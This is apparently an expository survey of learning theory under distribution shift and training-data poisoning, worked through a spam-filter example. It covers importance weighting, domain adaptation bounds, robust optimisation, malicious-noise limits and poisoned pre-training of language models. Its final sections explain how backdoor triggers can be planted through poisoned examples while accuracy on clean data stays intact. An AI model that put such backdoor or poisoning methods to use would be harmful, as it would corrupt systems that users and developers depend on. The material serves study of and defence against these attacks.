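Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, proved a guarantee that depends on the second moment. For a finite class and a largest weight M, with probability at least 1−δ the risk under P exceeds the weighted training error by at most

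2M · (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(3n) + √[2 · E(w²) · (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n]

With a million filters, 10,000 messages and δ = 0.05, this is about 9 points. The same formula without weights gives 5.9. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the largest possible weighted loss, would give about 30 points. Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower bound that grows with the second moment, so a better proof could not remove that dependence.

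The effective sample size shrinks quickly as the group becomes rarer in the training data. In each row below, Portuguese messages make up 10 per cent of real mail.

| Portuguese share of training data | Weight of a Portuguese message | Second moment | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 100% of n |
| 1% | 10 | 1.8 | 55% of n |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10.8 | 9% of n |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 100.8 | 1% of n |
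| None | undefined | infinite | no valid estimate |

If the training distribution contains no Portuguese messages, the method fails completely because there are no Portuguese examples to weight. Filter A's weighted error averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 per cent regardless of how it treats Portuguese messages. Its true risk could be anything from 1.8 to 11.8 per cent, and no amount of data from P′ would narrow that range.

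Importance weighting can also fail when the training data cover everything in principle. Cortes and colleagues give the example of two bell curves with the same centre, where P has a standard deviation of 10 and P′ has one of 1. A sample from P′ contains very few points far from the centre, and those few get enormous weights and largely determine which model ERM selects. The second moment of the weights is finite only if the standard deviation of P′ is more than about 0.71 times that of P. In a simulation with mixtures of bell curves, a ratio of 0.3 left the error close to 50 per cent even with 5,000 training points, while at 0.75 learning succeeded fairly quickly. The weights have no upper limit at 0.75, but Cortes and colleagues proved that a finite second moment is enough for a guarantee. In its simplest version, the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(3/8) instead of 1/n^(1/2).

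Their analysis assumes the weights are known. In practice developers usually have to estimate them, which adds further error. Weighting also doesn't change the training error of a model that fits every training example, since that error is zero under any weights. If a class contains several such models, weighting does not help ERM select the one that does best on Portuguese.

### The domain adaptation bound

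Two distributions can be far apart in total variation for reasons that are irrelevant to the filter. If every message carries its date, spring mail and autumn mail have no message in common, and TV is 1. A filter that scores only the words in the body cannot make use of the date. Total variation is also impossible to estimate accurately from finite samples if nothing else is known about the distributions. For these reasons Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, replaced it with a divergence that counts only differences that the hypothesis class can detect. Their bound, for the 0–1 loss and every model f in H, is

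R(f) ≤ R′(f) + ½D + J

R′(f) is the risk under the training distribution, which the theorems for honest samples relate to the training error.

D is the divergence between the inputs. Any two models in the class disagree at some rate under P and at some rate under P′. Half of D is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of models, and it is never more than TV. Unlabelled messages from both distributions are enough to estimate D if the class has finite VC dimension. A rough method is to train a classifier to tell training messages from messages in use. If the classifier can hardly do better than chance, the two distributions differ little in ways that models in the class can detect.

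J is the joint error, the lowest value of R(h) + R′(h) that a single model h in the class can achieve. It is small if some model works well on both distributions. If no model does, the fact that a model works well on the training distribution gives no reason to expect it to work well in use.

The proof is short. Let h be the model with the lowest joint error. If f is wrong on a message, then either h is wrong on it too or f and h disagree, so

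R(f) ≤ R(h) + P(f and h disagree)

Moving from P to P′ changes the probability that f and h disagree by at most ½D. Under P′, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that probability is at most R′(f) + R′(h). Adding these bounds to R(h) gives R′(f) + ½D + R(h) + R′(h), and the last two terms sum to J.

The domain adaptation bound can be looser than the total variation bound. If filter B is the best joint model in the example, J is 3.1 + 3.7 = 6.8 points. With ½D at 9 points, the limit on filter A's risk under P is 18.4 per cent, compared with 11.6 per cent from total variation. The domain adaptation bound is more useful where P and P′ differ in many details that don't affect the predictions of any model in the class.

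J is also difficult to measure. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating the label-related term usually takes at least some labelled examples from P. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that anyone with enough such examples to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a model from another distribution. In their experiments on product reviews, they assumed that J was negligible, reasoning that words of praise and complaint mean much the same whatever the product.

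### Why the joint error cannot be dropped

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no alternative to ERM can do without J, even if labels depend on inputs in the same way under both distributions. This holds however many labelled examples from P′ and unlabelled examples from P the learner has.

Their construction uses a fine grid of points between 0 and 1. P′ is spread evenly over the odd-numbered points, which all have the label 0, and P is spread evenly over the even-numbered points. The class consists of threshold rules, which give one label below a cut-off and the other above it. These rules can barely distinguish the odd points from the even ones, so D is tiny. Covariate shift holds automatically because no input occurs under both distributions. But the even points could all have the label 0 or all have the label 1, and the learner's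 data would be the same in both cases. The risks under P of any model it returns add up to 1 across the two cases, so for at least one labelling the learner has a risk of at least one half with probability at least one half. J is zero if the even points have the label 0 and close to 1 if they have the label 1, so the learner cannot determine J from its data.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved a matching result for D, the difference between the input distributions that the class can detect. When D is large, a small joint error J and covariate shift are not enough either. When both J and D are small, plain ERM already works, so assuming covariate shift does not improve the worst-case guarantee.

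They also showed how badly importance weighting can go wrong when the labels change. In their example, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct label is 1 up to 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 again above 0.9. Each threshold rule gives the label 1 below its cut-off and 0 above it, so ERM puts the cut-off at 0.7 and mislabels the top tenth. When the classifier is used, all inputs lie in that top tenth. If their labels are still 1, ERM is always wrong, while a method that reweights the training data towards the top tenth is nearly always right. If the labels there have changed to 0, these results are reversed. The labelled training data and the unlabelled data from use are identical in both cases.

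The same difficulty affects neural networks that learn an internal representation in which the inputs from P and P′ look alike. Researchers hope that a classifier with few errors on P′ will then also do well on P. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample. A representation can match the two sets of inputs while pairing spam from one with legitimate mail from the other.

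Unlabelled examples from P can still reduce the number of labelled examples needed. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner studied cases with very strong assumptions about how P and P′ are related, in which a small class contains a perfect model for P. Even in these cases, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some of them, however, most of the examples can be unlabelled ones from P, and the number of labelled training examples needed is only what the VC dimension would normally require.

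### Distributionally robust optimisation

A developer who does not know P may still be able to name a set U of distributions that probably contains it. Distributionally robust optimisation selects the model whose worst risk over that set is lowest:

minimise over f in H: max over D′ in U of R(f; D′)

where R(f; D′) is the risk of f under D′. If P is in U, the risk under P is at most this worst risk.

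In one common form, U consists of all mixtures of some named groups. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest error, so the method minimises the error on the worst group. Filter A's worst group error is 60 per cent and filter B's is 10, so the method selects B. It requires a language label for each training message, but not an estimate of how common Portuguese will be in real mail. It also does not protect groups that nobody has defined.

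Preparing for the worst mixture can lead to many more errors if that mixture never occurs. A third filter that errs on 9 per cent of messages in each language would be preferable to B by this standard, although its risk under P is 9 per cent and B's is 3.7 per cent. The choice between them is also unreliable, because only about 100 of 10,000 training messages are in Portuguese, so the margin on that group is again about 14 points.

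Another option is to let U contain every distribution within a given distance of P′. With total variation and the 0–1 loss, this gives no improvement over ERM. The worst distribution within a distance of 0.09 moves 9 per cent of the probability from messages that the filter gets right to messages that it gets wrong, which raises every imperfect filter's risk by 9 points (up to a limit of 100 per cent). Filter A's worst-case risk is 11.6 per cent and filter B's is 12.1, so the method picks A, as ERM does. To do better, the developer has to know something about the direction of the shift as well as its size.

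*Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) constructs a set that allows for three sources of error at once: sampling error, poisoning and small alterations to inputs at the time of use. The developer sets a limit on the share of poisoned examples, a limit on the alterations and a parameter that controls the probability of failure. As long as the real tampering stays within these limits, the worst-case training loss is, with high probability, an upper bound on the loss in use. The theorem takes these settings as given, and Bennouna and colleagues chose them using validation data in their experiments.

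A robust objective can also overfit. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst small alteration of each training example, which amounts to distributionally robust optimisation over a particular set of distributions. That set accounts for altered inputs but not for the difference between the sample and the distribution it came from. Bennouna and colleagues proved that the resulting generalisation gap is strictly larger than that of ERM.

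### The value of a few examples from P

Labelled examples from P remove much of the ambiguity behind the impossibility results. Suppose the company adds k labelled messages from real mail to its n messages from P′. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analysed learners that minimise a weighted average of the two training errors, with weight α on the error on real mail and 1−α on the error on messages from P′. Their bound has a term for chance variation, which is smaller when the learner uses all the data, and a term for the difference between the distributions, which is smaller when it uses only the k messages.

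If A is the sum of ½D, J and the error in estimating D, and d is the VC dimension, then α = 1 minimises the bound once k reaches about d/A². Beyond that point the learner should ignore the data from P′, even if there are infinitely many. In an illustration based on product reviews, with d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 examples. This figure is rough because it comes from minimising an upper bound. In experiments with clothing reviews as the target and reviews of other products as the training source, the weight that minimised an approximation to the bound also gave a low test error.

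More recent work gives rates that no method can beat. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, study a class of problems with two labels in which the boundary between the labels under P′ may be tilted relative to the boundary under P. Let s be the strength of the part of the training signal that points in the right direction, and let τ be the largest possible size of the part that points elsewhere. For a fixed number of input dimensions, and within certain ranges of s and τ, the lowest achievable worst-case excess risk is of the order of

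1/(k + s²/(1/n + τ²))

So n examples from P′ are worth about s²/(1/n + τ²) examples from P, up to constant factors. With s = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, 100 examples from P′ are worth about 20 from P, 1,000 are worth about 71, and 10,000 are worth about 96. The value can't exceed s²/τ² = 100 examples from P, however large n is. Unlimited data from P′ would determine P′ exactly, but several versions of P would still be compatible with it, and only examples from P can distinguish them. If τ is zero, there is no limit, and every additional example from P′ helps.

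Chen and Feng also give a method that comes within a logarithmic factor of this rate without knowing s or τ. It fits a model with the help of the data from P′, then uses separate examples from P to decide whether to keep it. If the data from P′ are useless or misleading, the method falls back on the examples from P and does at most a logarithmic factor worse than it would have with those alone.

Mixing the two kinds of data can help in one region of the input space and do harm in another. Chen and Feng describe each distribution as casting a vote at every input. The size of the vote depends on how common the input is under that distribution and how strongly the distribution favours one label there. Suppose that at some input the vote is 0.2 under P and −0.3 under P′. If the data from P′ have a fraction u of the total weight, the combined vote is 0.2 − 0.5u, and the combined data favour the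 wrong label once u exceeds 0.4. The threshold may be quite different at another input, so a single weight for the whole dataset is a compromise.

Weighting cannot exploit some useful data. If the labels under P′ are systematically the reverse of those under P, flipping them gives an accurate model. Chen and Feng proved that a standard type of support vector machine trained on the original labels cannot match this accuracy with any choice of non-negative weights. When k is at most n/2, the weighted machine's worst-case risk is exponentially larger than that of the best unrestricted method.

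*Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) shows that in linear regression, for certain relations between the two datasets, the best possible error falls at a strictly faster rate with data from both P and P′ than with data from either alone. It also shows that a learner can match the best rates using only the examples from P and a model already trained on P′. For several training sources, *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (2026) derives the best rate for a learner that knows in advance how biased each source may be. The rate involves choosing the best subset of sources. With a single source, this means choosing whether to include it.

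These results are for linear models, support vector machines and similar methods. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists extending transfer-learning theory to modern machine learning architectures as an open problem, along with developing methods that still perform well when some sources are badly mismatched.

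## Theorems on poisoning and average error

Suppose an attacker writes 3 per cent of the company's training messages. If the company could find the filter with the fewest training errors, the poisoned messages would add at most about three errors per hundred genuine messages, apart from sampling error, whatever they contained. In practice, developers minimise other losses, under which a single poisoned example can do unlimited damage.

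### An upper limit for the 0–1 loss

Let R_Q(f) be the risk of a model f on the poison. Its risk under the training distribution is then

R′(f) = (1−ε)R(f) + εR_Q(f)

Let f be the model in the class with the lowest R′, and let g again be the best model in the class for P. Since R′(f) is at most R′(g),

(1−ε)R(f) + εR_Q(f) ≤ (1−ε)R(g) + εR_Q(g)

Rearranging gives

R(f) − R(g) ≤ [ε/(1−ε)] · [R_Q(g) − R_Q(f)] ≤ ε/(1−ε)

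The last step holds because 0–1 risks lie between 0 and 1. The limit is 3.1 percentage points at a poison rate of 3 per cent, 11.1 points at 10 per cent, and 100 points at 50 per cent, where it guarantees nothing.

The same argument can be made by counting errors. Suppose 300 of 10,000 training messages are poison. Under ERM, each extra error on a genuine message must be offset by at least one fewer error on a poisoned message, so there can be at most 300 extra errors among the 9,700 genuine messages, or 3.1 per cent. This version holds even if the poison is not a random sample from a fixed Q, so the attacker can write each message after seeing all the earlier ones.

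With a finite sample, the limit becomes (ε + 2t)/(1−ε), where t is the margin from uniform convergence. In the earlier example, with a million filters and 10,000 messages, 2t is 5.9 points and the limit is 9.2 points. With a million messages, the limit falls to 3.7 points.

Learning takes a great deal of data when the poison rate is very close to the highest that any learner could tolerate. That limit is e/(1+e), where e is the error that the learner has to achieve. Let Δ be the gap between the limit and the actual poison rate. When Δ is small compared with e, *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that minimising training errors takes at least about d·e/Δ² examples, where d is the VC dimension. For a target error of 3.2 per cent, the limit is about 3.1 per cent, and a poison rate of 3 per cent requires at least about 31,500 times d examples, up to a constant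 factor.

### Why no learner can do better

The threshold e/(1+e) comes from Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, which studies malicious noise, a model that Valiant introduced in 1985. Each time the learner requests an example, it receives a genuine one with probability 1−ε. Otherwise, an attacker supplies any example they choose. The attacker knows P, the correct rule and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power.

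Kearns and Li's original proof gives the learner separate sources of positive and negative examples. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, has a simpler version with one source and two inputs. Applied to the spam filter, it runs as follows. Two filters in the class agree on all genuine mail except one particular newsletter, which one filter calls legitimate and the other calls spam. One of the two filters is perfect, but the learner does not know which. The newsletter makes up a share r of genuine mail, and every poisoned example is a copy of it with the wrong label. The learner then sees the newsletter with the correct label at a rate of (1−ε)r and with the wrong label at a rate of ε. These rates are equal if

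r = ε/(1−ε)

At ε = 0.03, r is 3.09 per cent. A set of 10,000 training messages contains, on average, 300 correctly labelled copies of the newsletter and 300 incorrectly labelled ones, whichever of the two filters is perfect. Any model that gives the newsletter a fixed label is wrong about it in one of the two cases, where its true risk is at least ε/(1−ε). This equals the upper limit for ERM, so no other method of choosing a fixed rule has a better worst-case guarantee. More data would not help, because the training distribution is the same in both cases.

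The argument applies to any class with two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another, which covers nearly every class of interest. However, the argument depends on choosing P to suit the poison rate. For a given P in which no common message is so ambiguous, the damage may be much smaller.

A learner that tosses a coin each time the newsletter arrives is wrong about it half the time in both cases, so its risk is half as large. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that a randomised learner can get arbitrarily close to half the limit for every class of finite VC dimension that contains the correct rule. The method runs ERM repeatedly and returns a random mixture of majority votes, each among at most seven models from the class. If no single input is common, the learner can fix the coin tosses in advance and obtain a deterministic model with about the same error.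 The full ε/(1−ε) is therefore unavoidable only if some inputs, like the newsletter, are common.

### Random mistakes

Random labelling errors do far less harm than malicious noise. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else. A model disagrees with the recorded label if it is wrong and the label is right, or if it is right and the label is wrong. The probability of this is

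(1−η)R(f) + η(1−R(f)) = η + (1−2η)R(f)

As long as η is below one half, a model with a lower true risk also has a lower expected training error. At η = 0.4, filters with true risks of 3 and 4 per cent have expected training errors of 40.6 and 40.8 per cent. With enough data, ERM still selects the better filter, but this takes about 25 times as much data as at η = 0, because the difference in expected training error is five times smaller.

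Diochnos also considers an attacker who can choose whether to flip the label of each randomly selected example, but cannot change the input. If the class contains a perfect model, this attack is no harder for ERM than random flipping. The attacker in Kearns and Li's proof does more damage by concentrating all the poison on one input.

### Attackers who choose what to replace

Under malicious noise, the attacker controls a random subset of the examples. In 2002, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced a stronger model called nasty noise. As *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) describes it, the attacker can inspect all the clean examples before deciding which to replace. This attacker can therefore remove inconvenient genuine examples as well as add false ones.

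The limit for ERM is then 2ε plus sampling error. If the attacker replaces εn examples, any model's error count changes by at most εn. The model ERM selects makes no more errors than g on the altered set, so it makes at most 2εn more errors than g on the original set. Because the original set is a random sample from the true distribution, uniform convergence turns this into a limit on the true risk.

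Blanc summarises Bshouty and colleagues' proof that the limit is tight. The proof resembles the argument for malicious noise, but the newsletter now makes up 2ε of genuine mail, or about 600 of 10,000 messages at ε = 0.03. The attacker changes the labels on 300 of these, so in both cases the learner again sees 300 copies with each label. A fixed rule therefore has a risk of 6 per cent in one of the two cases. Inspecting the inputs without their labels would not reveal the attack, because all the inputs are genuine.

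The table shows the lowest error that a learner can guarantee, ignoring sampling error, when the class contains the correct rule. ERM attains the values for a fixed rule.

| Attacker | Fixed rule | Randomised rule | Both at ε = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls a random share ε of examples | ε/(1−ε) | ½ · ε/(1−ε) | 3.1% and 1.5% |
| Replaces any share ε of examples | 2ε | 1.5ε | 6% and 4.5% |
| The same, but the learner knows the distribution of inputs | 2ε | ε | 6% and 3% |
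| Changes any share ε of labels only | 2ε | ε | 6% and 3% |

A learner that does not know the distribution of inputs can instead use a large enough set of unlabelled examples that nobody has tampered with. Blanc's results for randomised rules also show that clean unlabelled mail would be useful to the company even if its labelled mail were poisoned.

All these limits for ERM assume that the learner can find the model with the fewest training errors. For some classes this is computationally very hard. Kearns and Li proved that for rules of the form "spam if all of these features are present", an efficient learner that uses rules of the same form and tolerates close to the maximum poison rate would give a better approximation algorithm for set cover, a standard hard problem in computer science.

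A general way to make an efficient learner tolerate some poison is to train it on many samples and keep the model that does best on further data. If the learner needs m clean examples, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the tolerable rate of poisoning as roughly ln(m)/m. At that rate, about one in every m samples of m examples contains no poison. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) extends the result to nasty noise. For m = 10,000, however, the tolerable rate is only about 0.09 per cent.

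### Losses without an upper limit

Developers usually avoid the computational problem by minimising a surrogate loss, such as log loss for classifiers and language models or squared loss for numerical predictions. The support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys), where y is the label, +1 or −1, and s is the model's score. All three losses can be arbitrarily large on a single example, so the last step in the derivation of ε/(1−ε) fails. For a loss that never exceeded M, the limit would be Mε/(1−ε).

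The mean, which minimises the total squared distance to the data, illustrates the problem. If 99 genuine values are near 0 and one false value is 10,000, the mean is about 100. Moving the estimate from 0 to 100 adds about 99 × 100² = 990,000 to the loss on the genuine values, but it reduces the loss on the false value by 1,990,000, from 10,000² to 9,900². At the same poison rate of 1 per cent, a false value of a million would move the mean by 10,000. The median, which minimises the sum of absolute distances, would stay near 0. Robust estimators use this kind of resistance to extreme values.

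The same can happen to a classifier. Suppose a filter multiplies the number of times a certain word occurs by a weight w and calls the message spam if the result is positive. In 99 genuine training messages the word occurs once, and all 99 are spam. The attacker adds one message labelled "legitimate" in which the word occurs 200 times. The total hinge loss on these messages is

99 · max(0, 1−w) + max(0, 1+200w)

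At w = 1 the filter classifies all the genuine messages correctly, but the poisoned message alone has a loss of 201. The total loss is lowest, at 99.5, when w = −0.005, where the filter gets the poisoned message right and all 99 genuine ones wrong. Minimising squared loss or log loss also gives a negative w. ERM with the 0–1 loss would give a positive w, which makes one error instead of 99.

Nelson and colleagues' attack ruined SpamBayes at a poison rate of about 1 per cent. This is compatible with the 0–1 limit for a similar reason. SpamBayes computes word scores from counts and does not choose the filter with the fewest training errors.

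### The influence of a small amount of poison

For a model with a smooth loss, it is possible to calculate how far a small amount of poison moves the parameters. Let L_P(θ) and L_Q(θ) be the expected losses on genuine and poisoned examples when the model has parameters θ, and let θ₀ be the best parameters for genuine data. At the minimum for the mixture, the gradients balance:

(1−ε)∇L_P(θ) + ε∇L_Q(θ) = 0

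Near θ₀, the gradient of L_P is approximately K(θ − θ₀), where K is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for θ and dropping terms of order ε² gives

θ − θ₀ ≈ −ε · K⁻¹∇L_Q(θ₀)

Statisticians call the factor that multiplies ε an influence function. Poison has the most influence when the gradient of its loss at θ₀ is steep and lies along directions in which the genuine loss is nearly flat.

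The parameters therefore move in proportion to ε, but the excess risk grows only as ε², because θ₀ minimises L_P and a small step away from it barely changes L_P. If v = ∇L_Q(θ₀), the excess risk for small ε is approximately ½ε² · vᵀK⁻¹v.

Damage can be large even when it grows only with the square of the poison rate. If the false values are 10,000 and the genuine values are near 0, a poison rate of 1 per cent moves the mean by 100 and adds 10,000 to the squared loss. A rate of 0.1 per cent moves the mean by 10 and adds 100 to the squared loss. The attacker can make the coefficient of the quadratic as large as the permitted examples allow.

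The influence calculation also does not contradict the lower bounds for 0–1 loss, which grow in proportion to ε. Those bounds use a different P for each poison rate and a loss that jumps from 0 to 1, whereas the influence calculation keeps P and Q fixed as ε shrinks and assumes a smooth loss.

### Poisoned pre-training and non-integer exponents

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, tested how the damage grows with the poison rate in language models. They pre-trained models similar to the open OLMo family on text in which they had corrupted a controlled fraction of the tokens. For each poison rate, they also trained a clean model with the same architecture, number of tokens and training schedule, and compared the two models' perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, so a relative increase of 1 per cent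 corresponds to an increase of about 0.01 in log loss.

The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed a power law, Cεᵃ, where ε is the poison rate and the exponent a was not an integer. Both C and a drifted during training and varied with model size. If a were 1.5, doubling the poison rate would multiply the increase by about 2.8, compared with 4 if a were 2. Halder and colleagues measured general performance on clean text, not backdoor success, and they used higher poison rates than backdoor studies typically do.

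They proved that such an exponent cannot arise under the assumptions of the influence calculation. If the losses are analytic (smooth enough to equal their own power series) and θ₀ is a minimum with curvature in every direction, the excess risk is a series in whole powers of ε. The linear term vanishes if θ₀ also minimises the risk used for evaluation, so the leading term is normally ε². If the power law is exact, at least one of these assumptions must fail.

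An exact power law is hard to distinguish from an approximate one over a limited range of poison rates, because the sum of a linear and a quadratic term can look like a single power between 1 and 2. Stopping a model's training before the minimum does produce a linear term. Halder and colleagues consider this case and argue that it does not explain the exponents in their larger models.

Their own explanation starts from heavy-tailed data, in which very large values are rare but not negligible. Suppose that a genuine quantity exceeds u with probability proportional to u^(−q), where q is greater than 1, and that the learner truncates all values at a cut-off c. Truncation loses some of the genuine signal, which biases the estimate by an amount of order c^(−(q−1)). It also limits the poison, whose effect is of order εc. The two are equal when c is of order ε^(−1/q), so the best cut-off is higher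 when there is less poison. At that cut-off the error in the parameters is of order ε^(1−1/q), and the excess risk, which grows as its square, is of order

ε^(2−2/q)

With thinner tails, q is larger and the exponent approaches 2, as in the influence calculation. The non-integer power comes from adjusting the cut-off to the poison rate and would disappear if the cut-off were fixed.

Halder and colleagues worked this out exactly for a simplified form of linear regression, in which each training example provides information about only one parameter. The poisoned examples have labels shifted by an amount proportional to the cut-off. The exponent depends on φ, the ratio of parameters to training examples.

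If φ approaches zero before ε does, every parameter receives many genuine and many poisoned examples. The poison shifts each parameter by about εc, which adds (εc)² to the risk and leads to the exponent 2 − 2/q.

If φ stays fixed while ε approaches zero, each parameter receives only a few examples. Most parameters receive no poison, but a proportion of about ε/φ receive a poisoned example, with too few genuine examples to dilute it. The error on those parameters is of order c, so the poison adds a term of order εc² to the risk. Truncation now adds about c^(−q), and the best cut-off gives an excess risk of order ε^(q/(q+2)).

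| Tail exponent q | φ → 0 first: 2 − 2/q | φ fixed: q/(q+2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.67 |

At q = 2, cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 cuts the damage by a factor of 100 when data are plentiful, but only by a factor of 10 when φ is fixed. Simulations matched both formulas for q between 1.5 and 4. For q = 2, the measured exponent fell from 1.0 to 0.5 as φ increased.

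These exponents are proved for the simplified regression model. Applying them to language models relies on the hypothesis that the length of training acts as the cut-off. Gradient descent learns quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply and slowly where it is nearly flat, so a training run of length T leaves the flattest directions largely unlearned. Longer training learns more of the genuine signal in those directions, but also increases the poison's influence. If flat directions are common enough that the inverse of the curvature has a heavy tail, the balance between these two effects gives a power law with a non-integer exponent.

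Halder and colleagues found signs of such a heavy tail in a model with 168 million parameters trained on 3 billion tokens, though parts of their numerical analysis were unreliable. They also had to assume that the training runs ended near the point where the two effects balance. That point depends on the poison rate, and they could not control it directly. Their theorem on smooth models shows that a non-integer exponent needs some explanation of this general kind, but it does not show that heavy tails are the right explanation.

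They also expect the exponent to change at very low poison rates, once ε falls below the effective number of parameters per example. Extrapolating from heavily poisoned runs to a rate of one in a million would therefore be unreliable.

### Data that protect linear models

For linear classifiers, the damage depends strongly on the data. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues ran four leading attacks on undefended support vector machines and logistic regression, adding poison equal to 3 per cent of the clean training set. With that much poison, ERM with the 0–1 loss would lose at most 3 percentage points of accuracy, plus sampling error.

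The largest increase in error that the four attacks caused in support vector machines varied widely by dataset. It was less than 4 percentage points for telling handwritten 1s from 7s or 6s from 9s, about 9 on Dogfish, a set of pictures of dogs and fish, and more than 30 on Enron, a collection of spam and legitimate email. The attacks performed similarly on most datasets, so the differences come mainly from the data.

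Low error before an attack did not protect against poisoning. Suya and colleagues removed the 3 per cent of Enron messages closest to the boundary between the two labels. The filtered dataset had the lowest initial error of all the datasets, but the attacks still raised its error by more than 30 points. Adult, a census dataset, had the highest initial error yet resisted the attacks well.

To explain these results, Suya and colleagues derived the optimal attack for a one-dimensional problem with bell-shaped distributions, and an upper limit on the damage for general distributions. A linear model is better protected when, along the direction it uses to separate the two classes, the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the examples the attacker may submit span a small range. The first two properties leave few genuine examples near the boundary, so the attacker has to move it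 a long way to cause many errors. The third limits how much loss one poisoned example can cause.

The one-word filter shows the effect of that range. If the filter records only whether the word occurs, the attacker's message counts as one occurrence instead of 200. The hinge loss is then lowest at w = 1, and the filter gets all 99 genuine messages right. Data cleaning that rejects extreme examples works in a similar way.

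Suya and colleagues found that these properties largely explain the differences between the datasets. Four known attacks produced only small increases on the handwritten digits, but a better attack might do more damage.

### What the attacker knows

Most strong attacks rely on full knowledge of the training data. In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2021) asked whether data-oblivious attackers, who choose the poison without seeing the clean training set, could do as much harm as data-aware attackers, who see it first.

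For a classification problem with a linear boundary, they constructed a case in which the data-aware attacker can raise the error in proportion to ε. An oblivious attacker can raise the expected error only by an amount of order ε², provided the training set is large enough. This is because only poison very close to the true boundary has any effect. An oblivious attacker does not know where the boundary is, so only a small share of the poison lands close enough, and that share is proportional to ε. If the constant factors were similar, the data-aware attacker would do about 100 times as much damage at a poison rate of 1 per cent.

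Deng and colleagues also ran an experiment based on this construction, with 20 trials and the same ERM algorithm for every attacker. The data-aware attack raised the error linearly with the poison rate, while three oblivious strategies had no consistent effect. The theorem covers the oblivious strategies they didn't test in this setting. The gap between data-aware and oblivious attacks can be even wider if attackers remove examples instead of adding them.

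Despite this result, secrecy does not always protect a training set. The attacker in Kearns and Li's proof never looks at the sample and needs to know only which newsletter is common enough and what its correct label is. A spammer could learn both by subscribing to the newsletter.

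## Theorems on poisoning and chosen inputs

The limits on average error do not prevent an attacker from making a model fail on chosen inputs, because those inputs may be so rare that they hardly affect the average. A spam filter with a backdoor can even have a true risk of zero and still let through every spam message that contains the trigger.

### Accurate on genuine mail, wrong on the trigger

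The risk under the training distribution, R′(f), is again (1−ε)R(f) + εR_Q(f). The risk on the poison, R_Q(f), cannot be negative, so leaving it out gives

R(f) ≤ R′(f)/(1−ε)

At a poison rate of 1 per cent, a filter with a risk of 0.5 per cent under P′ has a true risk of at most about 0.505 per cent. A filter that does well on the poisoned distribution therefore also does well on genuine mail, whatever the attacker wrote.

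Now suppose the unusual phrase never occurs in genuine mail, and every poisoned message is spam that contains the phrase and is labelled "legitimate". A filter that fits P′ perfectly has R′(f) = 0, so R(f) and R_Q(f) are both zero. It classifies all genuine mail correctly and gives the attacker's false label to spam with the phrase. It can do both because messages with the phrase have probability zero under P.

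Testing on fresh genuine mail cannot reveal the backdoor. If the company instead sets aside some of the messages it collected for testing, these include poisoned messages with the attacker's labels, and the backdoored filter scores up to one percentage point better than a clean one.

### Manoj and Blum's attack model

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when ERM learns such a backdoor. They assume two labels, each making up at least 2 per cent of genuine examples, and a hypothesis class that contains the correct rule. A patch function adds the trigger to an input without changing its correct label, since spam with the phrase is still spam. The attacker knows P, the correct rule and which patches are allowed. The attacker chooses a patch and a target label, draws m genuine examples with the other label, adds the trigger, relabels them with the target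 label and adds them to the training set. The attacker cannot remove or change clean examples.

For the attack to succeed, some model in the class must fit all the clean and poisoned examples. ERM must also return, with probability at least 1−δ, a model that gives the target label to all but a share *a* of the triggered inputs that should have the other label. This must hold for any number of clean examples. With enough of them, the model is also accurate on genuine data.

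Manoj and Blum describe the result as learning two classifiers in one. Suppose the filter adds up word scores and calls a message spam if the total is positive, and suppose the totals for genuine mail lie between −5 and 5. If a word never occurs in genuine mail, the clean data don't determine its score, so the attacker can set it with poisoned messages. A score of −10 lowers the total for any message containing the word to −5 or less, so the message passes as legitimate, while the totals for genuine mail stay the same.

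### Memorisation capacity

The scope for a second classifier depends on a quantity that Manoj and Blum call memorisation capacity. It is the largest number k of separate, non-empty sets of inputs such that, for each of the 2ᵏ ways to assign one label to each set, some model in the class

- gives every input in each set the assigned label, and
- agrees with the correct rule on genuine data with probability 1.

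For a backdoor, the capacity counts only sets that the attacker can produce by adding an allowed trigger to all the genuine inputs with one label. The capacity is at most the VC dimension d, because taking one input from each of the k sets gives k inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

If the capacity for such sets is at least 1, a successful attack exists, and the number of poisoned examples it needs is at most of the order of

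(d + ln(1/δ))/a

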